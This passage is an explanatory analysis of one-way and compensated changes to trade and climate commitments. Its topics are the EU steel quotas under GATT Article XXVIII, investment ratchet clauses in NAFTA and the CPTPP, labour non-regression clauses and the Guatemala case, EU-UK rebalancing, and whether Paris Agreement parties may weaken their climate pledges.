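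Much of the reserved half consists of quotas for individual countries. A country receives one for a product if it supplied at least 5 percent of the EU's imports in 2022–24. Free-trade partners share the remainder on a first-come, first-served basis. A country quota is worth more than access to the same quantity in a shared quota, because competitors cannot fill it first.

South Korea received its own quota of 2.073 million tonnes, 19.7 percent less than the year before. It can also compete for at least 1.475 million tonnes of the shared free-trade quotas. Lee reports that the trade minister had made a Korea-only quota the main goal of the talks. If the EU had cut Korea's own quota by the overall 46 percent, Korea would have kept about 1.4 million tonnes, roughly 670,000 less than it received.

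The Pioneer's *India secures steel export quota to EU under FTA* (2026) reports that India is due to receive about 1.64 million tonnes in country quotas, compared with current exports of about 4 million tonnes a year. Of this, 946,616 tonnes is India's WTO quota, and Business Standard's *India gains wider EU steel access under FTA, but carbon levy remains* (2026) describes the other 694,853 tonnes as an additional preferential quota under a new free-trade agreement. The additional quota is partly in return for concessions India is making in that agreement.

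The Commission says that its talks allowed free-trade partners to keep their "overall level of concessions" and that a significant number of them have provisionally accepted their quotas, but it does not name them. There is a reasonable case for treating these quotas as compensation, because governments may agree on any form of compensation, and a country that values certainty may prefer its own steel quota to a lower duty on an unrelated product.

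But the quotas are mostly what remains of the old promise, and under the quota formula, negotiators subtract them before they calculate compensation. As a rough illustration, if all 4 million tonnes of India's exports fell under the measure, adding 10 percent for future growth would give 4.4 million tonnes, and subtracting its country quotas of 1.64 million would leave about 2.8 million. This probably overstates India's loss, because the real calculation would cover each product's total imports and India can also compete for shared quotas. Even so, the 1.64 million tonnes already reduce the calculated loss, so they can't also count as compensation for the rest.

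The total quota is also fixed, so when the Commission gives Korea more, it leaves less for other exporters. An ordinary tariff cut on cameras, by contrast, would create new opportunities to trade. Exporters without a free-trade agreement therefore lose some quota to those with one. The restrictions may also raise prices for European companies that use steel.

For most partners, then, the published terms only reduce the loss. They would look more like compensation if the provisional agreements also lowered duties on other products, but the Commission's account does not mention any such cuts. Governments can still accept a smaller loss to avoid a dispute. Article XXVIII requires negotiators only to try to preserve the overall balance, and a partner that settles gives up its right to respond.

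The volumes are not fully secure either, because the Commission can change the total to anywhere between 14.4 and 22.2 million tonnes without a new law, subject to objections from the European Parliament or the member governments. The lower limit is more than a fifth below the current total. When the Commission divides the total among countries, it must take any Article XXVIII agreements into account, which may give some protection to partners that have settled.

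### Complaints, and a deadline in July 2027

Japan has had a free-trade agreement with the EU since 2019, but on 1 July five Japanese steel industry groups called the EU's steel measure "inappropriate and regrettable" and unfair to Japan, according to Argus Media's *Japan steel groups slam new EU safeguard measure* (2026).

At a WTO committee meeting in October, Japan objected that the EU appeared to be keeping restrictions equivalent to its expired safeguard (WTO, 2026). Japan and Indonesia questioned whether this was consistent with the rules on safeguards, while China and Australia objected to how restrictive the measure was. The EU replied that the measure was not a safeguard. Japan and Korea also raised concerns about the United Kingdom, which had changed its steel concessions after its own safeguard expired. The United Kingdom likewise replied that its measure was not a safeguard.

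The regulation describes the measure as replacing the safeguard, which supports Japan's account of its purpose. A safeguard is temporary, and a government can impose one only after an investigation finds that rising imports are causing or threatening serious injury to its industry. But Article XXVIII lets a government withdraw a concession permanently without justifying it, as long as the government negotiates compensation or accepts withdrawals by others. Japan's objection would therefore be strongest if the EU failed to provide adequate compensation and also prevented its partners from withdrawing concessions in response.

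In October India's commerce minister, Piyush Goyal, warned more generally that the EU's rules could invite reciprocal trade barriers, according to EconoTimes' *India’s Goyal Warns EU Steel Rules Could Spur Trade Retaliation* (2026). But by early December 2026, no member appeared to have given notice of a withdrawal over steel or opened a formal WTO dispute about the measure.

*Asian, North African exporters seek EU TRQ adjustments* (Silva, 2026) reports that Japan and Korea have urged the EU to enlarge its flat steel quotas, citing people at an industry meeting in late November. European steelmakers reportedly plan to oppose the request. Russian airstrikes have stopped production at all of Ukraine's major steel plants, and the regulation allows the Commission to consider Ukraine's security situation when it distributes quotas. But *European Commission won’t renegotiate quotas with Ukraine*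 (Haas, 2026) reports that in October the Commission had no plans for new talks on Ukraine's quotas under the existing EU-Ukraine trade agreement.

The EU's partners originally had until 1 January 2027 to withdraw substantially equivalent concessions. In November the WTO's Council for Trade in Goods approved an EU request to extend the deadline to 1 July 2027. *Goods Council agrees to modernize notification reporting, reviews trade concerns* (2026) records that four members commented and most of them welcomed the extra time to negotiate.

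A partner may need to act somewhat earlier, because a withdrawal takes effect only 30 days after written notice. In 1974 the United States suggested that Article XXVIII might require members to give notice early enough for the 30 days to end within the six-month period. On that reading, a partner would need to give notice about steel by around the end of May 2027.

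## Clauses in trade agreements that allow change in one direction only

The EU could replace its zero-duty steel promise with a quota because Article XXVIII lets any WTO member withdraw a concession. Many trade agreements also contain clauses with no procedure for withdrawal. Ratchet clauses on services and foreign investment lock in each step a government takes towards openness. Non-regression clauses commit governments not to lower existing protection for workers or the environment, although some only require governments to try.

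### How a ratchet works

The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) required the United States, Canada and Mexico to treat investors from the other two countries no less favourably than their own. It also restricted the conditions they could place on investments, such as a minimum share of local content. All three countries wanted to keep some laws that conflicted with these rules, so each listed those laws in an annex.

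Article 1108, reproduced in Global Affairs Canada's *North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA)*, exempted the listed laws and any amendment that did not make a law less compatible with the rules than it was "immediately before the amendment". This phrase makes the clause a ratchet, because whenever a government opens up further, the more open law becomes the baseline for the next amendment.

Suppose a country lists in the treaty's annex a law that caps foreign ownership of telephone companies at 25 percent. It later raises the cap to 49 percent to attract capital. The treaty allows this because the law now treats foreign investors more equally, and 49 percent becomes the new baseline. A later government cannot return to 25 percent, even though the annex still lists that figure and the country never agreed to 49 percent in negotiations.

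A standstill would allow the return because its baseline stays at a fixed date. If that date is the day the treaty took effect, the government can go back to 25 percent but not below it. If the country has reserved the whole sector, neither limit applies.

| | Ratchet | Standstill | Reserved sector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap when the treaty takes effect | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Cap after the government opens up | 49% | 49% | 49% |
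| Lowest cap a later government may set | 49% | 25% | No minimum |

An ordinary tariff promise works more like a standstill. A country that charges less than its bound tariff, as Brazil did on retreaded tyres, may raise the duty again up to the bound rate. Under a ratchet, any increase would be a breach. The Paris Agreement's expectation of progression is like a ratchet in that its baseline moves, since each new climate pledge is compared with the party's previous one.

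The United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA) has since replaced NAFTA, but other agreements have copied NAFTA's formula. Article 8.15 of the EU-Canada trade agreement (CETA) uses almost the same words, according to the text on the website Lewik. So do Articles 9.12 and 10.7 of the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), whose members are countries around the Pacific and, more recently, the United Kingdom.

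The CPTPP also contains a standstill, because Viet Nam negotiated a three-year delay before the investment ratchet applied to it. According to Global Affairs Canada's *Consolidated TPP Text*, the baseline during those years was Viet Nam's law on the day the agreement took effect there. One of Viet Nam's listed restrictions caps foreign ownership in rail freight at 49 percent, as the World Trade Institute's *Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP)* (2018) records.

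If Viet Nam had raised this cap to 60 percent in the first year, it could have lowered it back to 49 percent in the third. It would have had to give the other parties 90 days' notice, and it could not have withdrawn the benefit from an investor who had already taken concrete action because of it. If the cap had still been 60 percent when the three years ended, the ratchet would have prevented Viet Nam from lowering it.

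### What happens when a government goes back

If a government tightens a listed law, the exemption doesn't cover the added restriction, and the treaty's ordinary rules apply to that restriction. Under NAFTA, a foreign investor could take the government to arbitration for its losses without waiting for its own government to bring a case. The CPTPP gives many investors a similar right, but a company that is still trying to invest can recover only what it lost in the attempt. If the telephone cap returned to 25 percent, a company that had planned to buy 40 percent might recover its legal fees but not its expected profits.

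Such an award leaves the promise unchanged, unlike a compensated tariff withdrawal. To make the 25 percent cap legal again, the government would need the other parties to agree to amend its list.

A new cap is easy to compare with an old one, but many amendments loosen one restriction and tighten another. The government might raise the telephone cap to 49 percent and require the chief executive to be a citizen. The law would be more compatible with the rule on equal treatment but less compatible with the rule on senior managers.

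Negotiators under Article XXVIII could offset a loss on one product with a gain on another, but the ratchet's wording leaves less room for this. In the CPTPP, an amendment loses its exemption if it makes the measure less compatible with the rule on equal treatment, MFN treatment, conditions on investment "or" senior managers. The "or" suggests that each rule counts separately. NAFTA had "and" in the same place, so its meaning was less clear.

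### Reserved sectors

Governments use a second annex to list sectors in which they want to remain free to tighten existing laws and adopt new restrictions. If the country had put telephone services in this annex, it could cut the cap from 49 percent to 25 percent, or to zero for new investors. But both NAFTA and the CPTPP forbid it to use a new law of this kind to force foreign investors, because of their nationality, to sell what they already own.

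Some policies are outside the ratchet in every sector. Under both agreements, a government may favour domestic companies when it buys goods and services or grants subsidies. Local governments may keep their existing restrictions without listing them, but the ratchet applies when they amend one.

A government can only loosen a restriction listed in the first annex, but it can add new restrictions in sectors listed in the second. A national law listed in neither annex must comply with the treaty from the start.

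### Promises not to lower labour and environmental protection

Governments may be tempted to weaken protections for workers or the environment to compete for trade and investment. NAFTA addressed this in Article 1114, under which a country "should not" relax health, safety or environmental measures to attract or keep an investment. If one country thought another had offered to do so, the article allowed it to request consultations but provided no further remedy.

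CAFTA-DR, the agreement between the United States, five Central American countries and the Dominican Republic, has a somewhat firmer clause on labour. Each country "shall strive to ensure" that it does not encourage trade or investment by weakening its labour laws in ways that reduce respect for internationally recognised labour rights. *Comparison of the Labor Provisions* (2005), by the US trade representative's office (USTR), described the same phrase, where it appears elsewhere in the chapter, as "an objective or aspiration".

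According to the Congressional Research Service's *DR-CAFTA Labor Rights Issues*, the only labour duty in DR-CAFTA subject to binding dispute settlement is a country's duty not to persistently fail to enforce its own labour laws. The maximum fine is $15 million a year for each violation. A government could therefore be fined for failing to enforce a labour law but not for repealing it.

The USMCA and the post-Brexit EU-UK Trade and Cooperation Agreement contain firmer promises, which forbid certain reductions in protection outright. The EU-UK clauses also set a baseline, the level of protection in place at the end of 2020, which makes them standstills. If the United Kingdom strengthened a labour law in 2023 and reversed the change in 2026, it would not have broken the promise, because protection would still be at its 2020 level.

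| Agreement | Promise | Link to trade or investment |
|---|---|---|
| NAFTA, Article 1114 | "Should not" relax health, safety or environmental measures | Meant to encourage investment |
| CAFTA-DR, Article 16.2.2 | "Shall strive to ensure" that it does not weaken labour laws | Meant to encourage trade or investment |
| USMCA, Article 23.4 | Must not waive or weaken laws that protect certain labour rights | Affects trade or investment |
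| EU-UK, Articles 387 and 391 | Must not reduce labour or environmental protection below its level at the end of 2020 | Affects trade or investment |

All four clauses cover only reductions in protection that are connected with trade or investment, because governments wrote them to prevent unfair competition. A cut in protection for civil servants, for example, would normally fall outside them. Under the older clauses, a complaining country would have to show why the other government relaxed its law. The newer clauses depend on the effect of the change instead, which avoids arguments about motive but requires evidence about markets.

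### The case against Guatemala

The first labour case that the United States brought to dispute settlement under a trade agreement, against Guatemala, showed how much evidence this takes. According to the International Labor Rights Forum's *Wrong Turn for Workers’ Rights*, the ruling came in June 2017, nine years after unions filed their complaint. The United States asked for a panel in 2011, then paused the case while the two governments negotiated a plan for better enforcement. It resumed the case in 2014 because Guatemala had not carried out key parts of the plan.

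The case concerned CAFTA-DR's duty to enforce existing labour law, not its softer clause against weakening that law. A country breaches the duty only if its failures to enforce form "a sustained or recurring course of action or inaction" and affect trade between the parties. The USMCA and EU-UK non-regression clauses also require an effect on trade or investment, so a complaint under them could face the same difficulty.

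The two governments disagreed about what it means to affect trade. Guatemala argued that the United States had to show a change in the price or quantity of traded goods. The three-member panel rejected this (Banks, Posner and Ramírez Hernández, 2017, *In the Matter of Guatemala*). An employer that saves money by breaking the law may keep the savings as profit, and exchange rates or the cost of materials may hide any effect on its prices. The panel also had no power to make employers disclose their accounts.

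The United States argued that any failure to enforce labour law met the trade requirement if it reduced an exporter's labour costs. The panel rejected this too, because it would have made the requirement almost meaningless. The panel asked whether a failure gave an employer engaged in trade "some competitive advantage". The advantage could be small, and the United States did not have to measure it precisely or show that Guatemala intended it, but it did have to provide some evidence that the advantage existed.

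The United States proved that Guatemala had failed to enforce court orders at eight worksites, affecting 74 workers. Many of the orders required employers to reinstate people they had dismissed for union activity. The panel found an effect on trade at only one of the eight, the clothing manufacturer Avandia.

| Employer | What happened | Why the panel did or did not find an effect on trade |
|---|---|---|
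| Four port companies | Guatemala did not enforce court orders against them | No evidence that exporters paid less for loading and unloading, or how much this mattered to their total costs |
| Avandia (clothing) | It dismissed nine union leaders, and seven were still not reinstated nine months later | The failure must have stopped workers from organising, which gave Avandia an advantage |
| Fribo (clothing) | It dismissed 15 workers and later took them back, but seven did not receive the back pay it owed them | No evidence of the effect on other workers' ability to organise |
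| Alianza (clothing) | It dismissed one worker | One dismissal was not enough to infer an effect on the whole workforce |
| Solesa (rubber) | It dismissed two workers | No adequate evidence that Solesa exported to another CAFTA-DR country |

The nine people dismissed at Avandia were the entire leadership of a union that was just forming. Even without testimony from other workers, the panel inferred that the company had escaped the risk of collective bargaining for a substantial period.

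But a single failure is not recurring, and the panel had too little evidence to call it sustained. The panel then assumed for the sake of argument that the eight failures together formed a recurring course, but it had no evidence that they had a combined effect on trade, for example by encouraging other employers to break the law. The United States therefore lost the claim. It also lost a second claim, about labour inspections, because it had proved only one failure.

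The United States lost partly because of how it presented its case. Banks and colleagues would have accepted approximate figures for port costs, and they suggested that union organisers could have described how the dismissals affected their work. But employers held much of the financial information, and workers who have seen colleagues dismissed for organising may be reluctant to testify.

### How the USMCA changed the burden of proof

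Under the original text of the USMCA, signed in 2018, a country that accused another of failing to enforce labour law had to prove that the failure affected trade. Some members of the US Congress criticised the agreement's labour and dispute settlement chapters, and negotiators changed them in a Protocol of Amendment (Congressional Research Service, 2023). A panel must now presume that the alleged failure affects trade or investment unless the accused country shows otherwise (Congressional Research Service, *USMCA*, 2026).

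Under this rule, Guatemala would have had to show that its failures at the ports, Fribo, Alianza and Solesa did not affect trade. If it could not, the panel would have counted eight failures as affecting trade instead of one. The United States would still have had to prove that the failures formed a sustained or recurring course of action or inaction, which the panel only assumed.

The USMCA also defines the effect on trade more broadly. A failure qualifies if it involves a company or industry whose goods or services the parties trade with each other. The United States made a similar argument in the Guatemala case, but the panel rejected it.

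### Rebalancing between the EU and the United Kingdom

A standstill does not help a country whose own standards rise while its partner's stay the same. If the EU introduced costly new environmental rules and the United Kingdom kept its 2020 rules, British companies might gain an advantage. Article 411 of the Trade and Cooperation Agreement covers this situation.

The article, quoted in the International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *A Few Quick Thoughts on the "Rebalancing" Provisions* (2020), recognises each side's right to set its own policies on labour, the environment, climate and subsidies. But if "significant divergences" materially affect trade or investment between them, either side may take rebalancing measures, such as a tariff. Each side's standards are therefore compared with the other's current standards rather than with its own past ones.

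The measures must be strictly necessary and proportionate. Before taking them, a side must have reliable evidence of the impact, notify the other side and consult it for 14 days. The other side can then ask for arbitration, and the arbitrators have 30 days to rule. As with substantially equivalent withdrawals under Article XXVIII, the side taking the measures does not have to show that the other has broken a promise.

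The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills suggests that the two sides wanted special procedures for such disputes because they considered the disputes political and hard to settle through a normal judicial process. The rest of Article 411 also allows for a political settlement. Either side may ask for a review of the agreement's trade provisions after four years, or sooner if rebalancing measures have become frequent. If the two sides cannot agree on changes, one side can terminate those provisions. EU Law Analysis (2021) shows that this review process is outside the agreement's ordinary dispute settlement.

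Neither side is known to have taken rebalancing measures or requested such a review. Official accounts describe a fairly cooperative relationship. The European Commission's report on 2024, published by EU Monitor, refers to "continued collaboration", and the UK government's *Trade and Cooperation Agreement implementation report, 2023-2024* (2025) describes a new strategic partnership agreed at a summit in May 2025. Without a case, it is hard to know how large a divergence must be to count as significant, or how arbitrators would calculate a proportionate response.

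### How much freedom later governments keep

The main objection to one-way clauses is that they let one government bind the next. Voters may elect a party that wants more domestic ownership of telephone companies, perhaps because foreign owners have invested too little, and then find that the party cannot reverse an earlier government's decision to raise the cap on foreign ownership. The earlier government may have raised the cap through an ordinary change in the law, without negotiating or receiving anything in return.

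Supporters can reply that governments choose which sectors to reserve. A country that expects to want more control over telephone companies can list them in the second annex, where the ratchet does not apply. This works well for sectors that negotiators already regard as sensitive, but less well for industries that hardly existed when they wrote the list. The lists can also be hard to follow. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a research institute critical of CETA, called that agreement's reservations and exceptions "complex, fragmentary".

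The labour clauses leave governments a different kind of freedom, over how they enforce labour law and what it says. Under CAFTA-DR, a country meets its duty to enforce labour law if it uses its discretion reasonably or if its conduct results from a good-faith decision about resources. A new government could move inspectors from factories to farms, for example, if it had a sound reason. It could also rewrite its labour laws, since the agreement recognises each country's right to set its own standards and only requires it to strive not to weaken protection for the sake of trade or investment.

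These replies are a stronger answer to the objection for labour law than for a listed investment restriction. A government may want to raise the telephone cap to 49 percent for a few years to see whether foreign capital improves the service. Under a ratchet, it cannot undo the change if the experiment fails, so it may leave the cap at 25 percent. Viet Nam's three-year standstill allowed such experiments while protecting investors who had already acted on the more open rule.

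## What the Paris Agreement says about a weaker climate pledge

Lawyers disagree about whether the Paris Agreement forbids a government to weaken its climate pledge. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) took a strict view in July 2025, but its opinion was advisory, and the agreement's own compliance committee is not allowed to examine what a pledge contains. A government that weakens its pledge also faces nothing comparable to the arbitration that a foreign company may bring against a government for tightening a listed investment law.

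### The provisions and their verbs

Suppose a country pledged in 2025 to cut its emissions by 50 percent by 2035. It could lower the target to 40 percent in 2027, or wait until its next pledge is due in 2030 and submit a weaker one. Article 4.11 covers changes to an existing pledge, and Article 4.3 covers the step from one pledge to the next. Much of the disagreement about these articles comes from the verbs in the treaty text.

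| Provision | Verb | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Article 3 | "will" | The efforts of all parties, including on finance and adaptation, progress over time |
| Article 4.2, first sentence | "shall" | Each party prepares, communicates and maintains successive NDCs |
| Article 4.2, second sentence | "shall" | Parties pursue domestic measures aimed at achieving their NDCs |
| Article 4.3 | "will" | Each new NDC goes beyond the current one and reflects the party's "highest possible ambition" |
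| Article 4.11 | "may" | A party adjusts its existing NDC to raise its ambition |

The first sentence of Article 4.2 requires a result, so a party that submits no pledge is in breach. The second sentence requires only an effort to meet the pledge. Shmakova (2026), in *States' Obligations in Relation to Nationally Determined Contributions under the Paris Agreement*, compares this kind of duty to that of a doctor, who must use all available skill but cannot guarantee that the patient will recover. One draft would have required parties to "implement" their pledges, but the final text requires them only to pursue measures with that aim.

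A government that expects to miss its climate target despite serious efforts therefore has much less legal reason to change the target than a government that wants to exceed a bound tariff.

Article 4.3 is more demanding than an ordinary ratchet, which lets a government stand still. A country that submitted the same target twice would not be going backwards, but it would not be progressing either. Voigt, Sauter and colleagues (2025), in *The Legal Power of Highest Possible Ambition*, explain that under the article, progression requires an increase and highest possible ambition determines its size. A country that could raise its target by 20 percent should not raise it by only 10 percent.

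### Why negotiators wrote "will"

A negotiating text from February 2015 contained the phrase "shall progressively enhance". The final versions used "will" instead of "shall". Shmakova concludes that governments deliberately avoided creating a legal obligation, but also avoided the weaker "should" and "may". The French and Russian texts, which are equally authoritative, follow the same pattern, using the present tense for firm duties and the future tense for Article 4.3.

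The change was part of a wider dispute over how far pledges should bind. The United States, China and India opposed binding pledges, in some cases because of bad experiences with the Kyoto Protocol, which set legally binding emission limits for developed countries. The EU and many developing countries, including small island states, wanted mandatory targets. The agreement refers to "contributions" rather than "commitments" because of this dispute.

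Negotiators also hoped that countries would strengthen their pledges without being forced to. The reasoning, as Rajamani (2024) describes it in *Interpreting the Paris Agreement in its Normative Environment*, was that as governments carried out their pledges, they would find opportunities to do more, start to work together and inspire each other to go further.

### Whether a country may lower its existing pledge

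Article 4.11 lets a party adjust its pledge at any time "with a view to enhancing its level of ambition". This clearly allows the country to raise its target from 50 to 60 percent in 2027. The article does not mention weaker pledges, so it is less clear whether the country may lower its target to 40 percent.

In 2017, the Trump administration considered staying in the Paris Agreement with a weaker pledge than President Obama's. Some White House lawyers feared that Article 4.11 prohibited this. Former American negotiators replied that the article encouraged stronger pledges without banning weaker ones. In June, President Trump announced that the United States would leave the agreement, so the administration never tested either reading.

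Shmakova argues that the Paris Agreement prohibits a party from weakening its pledge. The agreement's provision on adjustments gives only one purpose for them, to raise ambition. Negotiators also considered several exceptions in 2015 but adopted none. One would have let any party adjust its pledge in exceptional circumstances, for example if later rules differed greatly from those it had assumed. Others would have helped developing countries after an extreme natural event, or when they lacked adequate finance and technology.

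But the same drafts included the option "No other adjustments allowed", which would have expressly ruled out weaker pledges. Negotiators dropped this option too, so the drafting history does not clearly support either side. A better argument for a prohibition is that Article 4.11 would add little if parties could already change their pledges in either direction. Supporters of the permissive reading can reply that the article still encourages parties to do more between deadlines, and that permitting stronger pledges does not by itself forbid weaker ones.

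Whether a country may lower its target mid-term also affects its next pledge, because Article 4.3 measures progression from the party's "then current" NDC. If a country may lower its target from 50 percent to 40 percent in 2027, a 45 percent target in 2030 would count as progression, although it is weaker than the original. Prohibiting countries from lowering their targets mid-term would prevent this.

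Even the stricter readings leave some room for emergencies. According to Shmakova, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights concluded in May 2025 that weakening a pledge is generally contrary to the agreement, but that a state may do so in exceptional cases if it can justify the change objectively. Shmakova would not allow a state to weaken its pledge just because national circumstances had changed. Citing a 2017 article by Lavanya Rajamani and Jutta Brunnée on the American case, she does accept that a state might rely on the general excuses in international law for breaking an obligation.

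A country at war might need such an excuse, because the most it could do might fall below its old target. In that case, no realistic new pledge would be a progression.

### How much legal force progression has

Mayer (2024), in *The 'Highest Possible Ambition' on Climate Change Mitigation as a Legal Standard*, argues that Article 4.3 creates no obligation of its own, because negotiators chose "will" rather than "shall". The article still matters because states also have due diligence duties to make adequate efforts against climate change. These duties come from the UNFCCC, customary international law, human rights law and national law, but they do not specify what counts as adequate. A court applying one of them has to decide, and it can use the standard in Article 4.3, which governments have already accepted.

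Mayer would start with what a state can do rather than its fair share of a global target. Governments have never agreed on a formula for fair shares, and in the Paris negotiations they rejected a plan to divide a global emissions budget among themselves. A court could check a state's pledge against its own account of what is possible. The country that pledged 50 percent in 2025 would then have to explain why it could promise only 40 percent in 2030.

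Some scholars doubt that the standard constrains what a state can pledge. Mayer quotes Alexander Zahar's view that whatever ambition a state chooses "is its highest possible ambition", in which case no pledge could fall short. Mayer replies that lawyers should prefer an interpretation that gives a treaty's words some effect.

Voigt and colleagues find a legal duty in the Paris Agreement itself. They treat the "will" in Article 4.3 as weaker than "shall" but stronger than "should". They also read Article 4.3 together with Article 4.2, which requires each party to prepare a pledge, so that Article 4.3 describes the care a party must take in preparing it. The parties later agreed that each must explain how its pledge addresses Article 4.3. The EU made a similar argument to the ICJ, saying that Article 4.3 sets a standard of behaviour and does not promise a particular result.

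By 2024, 98 percent of parties had included some information on progression and ambition with their pledges. This suggests that governments take Article 4.3 seriously enough to address it. But Voigt and colleagues acknowledge that parties used such different measures that it is hard to assess objectively whether a pledge meets the standard.

In many cases, both readings would lead to the question of whether the state made enough effort. They differ on where the duty comes from. Mayer holds that a claimant must find it in some other rule, such as a human rights treaty. Voigt and colleagues hold that a party can breach the Paris Agreement itself by carelessly submitting a weak pledge.

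Minnerop (2025), in *Nationally Determined Contributions Post-Global Stocktake*, goes further and argues that an NDC binds the state once the secretariat registers it. A state that lowered its target would then be changing its own legal commitment, not just a plan. Shmakova disagrees, except where a state has chosen to make its target binding, as the EU has.

### The ICJ's opinion

The UN General Assembly asked the ICJ in 2023 to advise on states' climate obligations. The Court rejected some states' argument that the content of a pledge was entirely up to them. It said that Article 4.3 was not "merely hortatory" and that "will" is "used here in a prescriptive sense". It concluded that a party's NDCs "must become more demanding over time", although the article does not define precisely what counts as a progression.

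The Court relied partly on other provisions, which require parties to explain and account for their pledges. It reasoned that these rules "would be meaningless if the parties had unfettered discretion". It also cited the customary duty to prevent significant harm to the environment. Each party must therefore do its utmost to make its pledge as ambitious as possible, and all the pledges together must be capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C. The Court accepted that the standard varies with a country's past emissions, level of development and circumstances.

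Under this opinion, the country would find it hard to defend a weaker pledge in 2030, but it is not certain that the pledge would automatically be a breach. The words "must become more demanding" suggest that it would. However, the Court also wrote that Article 4.3 reflects an "expectation" and described preparing a pledge as a matter of due diligence, so a state that had done its utmost might have a defence. The Court did not discuss Article 4.11 in its analysis of pledges, so it left the 2017 question open.

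Voigt and colleagues treat the opinion as confirmation of their view. Rajamani's *The International Court of Justice on the Mitigation Obligations* is more critical, even though she advised Vanuatu, a Pacific island state, in the proceedings. She notes that eleven of the nineteen paragraphs in Article 4 use "shall", so negotiators knew how to create a duty when they wanted one. Article 4.3 instead uses "will", and the article's other two uses of that word are plain predictions, for example that emissions will take longer to peak in developing countries. She reads Article 4.3 as a prediction that carries a strong expectation, but not as an obligation.

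Rajamani also questions the Court's reasoning for treating the content of a pledge as part of the duty to submit one. The Court borrowed this idea from a UNFCCC provision that requires developed countries to adopt climate policies. That duty is substantive, whereas the duty to submit an NDC is procedural, and she calls the extension "a bit more of a stretch". She finds the Court's reasoning stronger when it draws standards for pledges from climate science and from other rules of international law.

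Governments have given the opinion a mixed reception. The decisions of the November 2025 climate conference in Belém, Brazil, did not mention it, and Rajamani found references to it only in the recent pledges of small island states. According to Shmakova, the General Assembly voted 141 to 8, with 28 abstentions, to adopt a resolution supporting the opinion in 2026.

### What happens after a country weakens its pledge

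A country that submits a weaker pledge in 2030 must explain how it has addressed Article 4.3, but it judges its own progress. Under the guidance, it explains how "the Party considers" its pledge to be fair and ambitious. Shmakova found that governments have cited better reporting and new laws, as well as higher targets, as signs of progression. A country with a weaker pledge could also cite better reporting or new laws.

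The country must then report every two years on how it is carrying out the pledge. Experts check whether the report is clear and consistent, but the rules forbid them to review the "adequacy or appropriateness" of the pledge. Other governments also discuss the country's progress, but only in implementing and achieving its pledge. A lower target is easier to reach, so the country might look better in this process than if it had kept the 50 percent target and missed it.

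The global stocktake, held every five years, considers whether the parties' pledges are collectively strong enough. Its rules don't allow it to focus on individual parties, so it cannot single out a country that has weakened its pledge. The first stocktake, in 2023, found that the parties together were not on track to meet the agreement's goals. Each party must take the results into account when it prepares its next pledge, but decides for itself how to respond.

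The compliance committee set up under Article 15 deals with individual countries. In 2023 it found that the Holy See had not submitted a pledge and asked it to do so, and the Holy See complied. When 171 parties missed the deadline of February 2025, the committee opened proceedings on all of them and asked why they were late. By the end of the Belém conference in November, 122 of the 195 parties had submitted their new pledges.

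The Paris Agreement's rules expressly bar its compliance committee from considering the content of a pledge. A country that submits a much stronger pledge three months late has to answer to the committee, while a country that submits a weaker one on time does not. During the Paris negotiations, governments rejected proposals for an international review that would have approved each pledge.

A weaker pledge also gives no one a claim to compensation, even under Article 8. That article covers loss and damage from climate change, but it provides only for cooperation and support.

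General international law may offer a remedy. The ICJ concluded that those harmed by climate change may be entitled to "reparations" (Dunne, Gabbatiss and Lempriere, *ICJ*, 2025). But reparations, unlike compensation under Article XXVIII, are a remedy for breaking the law. An island state seeking them for a weaker pledge would first have to show that weakening the pledge was unlawful, which again depends on the meaning of "will".

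### What national courts have done

National courts apply their own law, so the limits on the agreement's committee and reviewers do not restrict them. Before the ICJ's opinion, the Supreme Court of the Netherlands ruled that the European Convention on Human Rights required the Dutch government to act in line with the 2°C goal, which the court took to mean cutting emissions by 25 percent between 1990 and 2020. Mayer notes that courts in several other countries dismissed similar cases, often because judges thought setting targets was not their job.

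Courts have since begun to use the opinion. In January 2026 the Hague District Court cited the ICJ when it ruled that the Netherlands was acting unlawfully because its climate policy did not make an equitable contribution to limiting warming to 1.5°C. Greenpeace and eight citizens of Bonaire, a Dutch island in the Caribbean, had brought the case. In August 2025 a federal court in Porto Alegre, Brazil, also relied on the opinion when it required the authorities to consider climate change when licensing coal-fired power plants. An appeal court overturned that decision, and in March 2026 the case was still awaiting a ruling on the merits.

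These courts compared national policy with the temperature goal, not with the country's previous pledge, and the two comparisons can lead to different conclusions. A country could strengthen a very weak pledge and still do far too little to limit warming to 1.5°C, or weaken an unusually ambitious one and still do its share. To challenge the weakening itself, a claimant would have to persuade a court to use Article 4.3 roughly as Mayer suggests, with the old pledge as evidence of what the country was able to do.

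## Whether successive climate pledges have progressed

India's climate pledge for 2035 sets higher targets than its pledge for 2030, but it would let the country's emissions grow faster. Each government judges whether its own pledges have progressed, so it can strengthen a pledge on one measure and loosen it on another.

### India's higher targets

India released its third NDC, which covers 2031–35, in March 2026. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* quotes the three main targets:

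- to cut the emissions intensity of GDP to 47 percent below its 2005 level by 2035, compared with 45 percent by 2030 in the previous pledge
- to have about 60 percent of electricity generating capacity use energy sources other than fossil fuels by 2035
- to expand forests and other tree cover enough to absorb 3.5 to 4.0 billion tonnes of CO2 equivalent by 2035, measured against 2005

Emissions intensity is the amount of greenhouse gas a country emits per unit of GDP. It can fall while total emissions rise. If an economy grows by 30 percent and its intensity falls by 10 percent, its emissions rise by 17 percent.

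A 2026 study from the University of Maryland, *Self-defined progression and the limits of the Paris ratchet*, accepts that India's pledge satisfies the wording of Article 4.3, because all three targets are higher than before. But India has five more years to make the extra two-point cut in emissions intensity, and the study finds that the required pace of decline after 2030 is only half that of the previous pledge.

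If India's emissions intensity in 2005 is set at 100, its targets are 55 by 2030 and 53 by 2035. Suppose intensity had fallen to 64 by 2020, which is consistent with the study's result. Meeting the 2030 target would then take a fall of about 1.5 percent a year, but going from there to the 2035 target would take only 0.74 percent a year. To keep up the earlier pace, India would have to reach about 51 in 2035, so its target would be a 49 percent cut from 2005 instead of 47 percent.

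When intensity falls more slowly, emissions can grow faster at any given rate of economic growth. The study tested growth rates from 5 to 8 percent a year and found the same pattern throughout. The round numbers above give these results:

| Economic growth per year | Emissions growth allowed, 2020–30 | Emissions growth allowed, 2030–35 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.4% | 4.2% |
| 6.5% | 4.9% | 5.7% |
| 8% | 6.4% | 7.2% |

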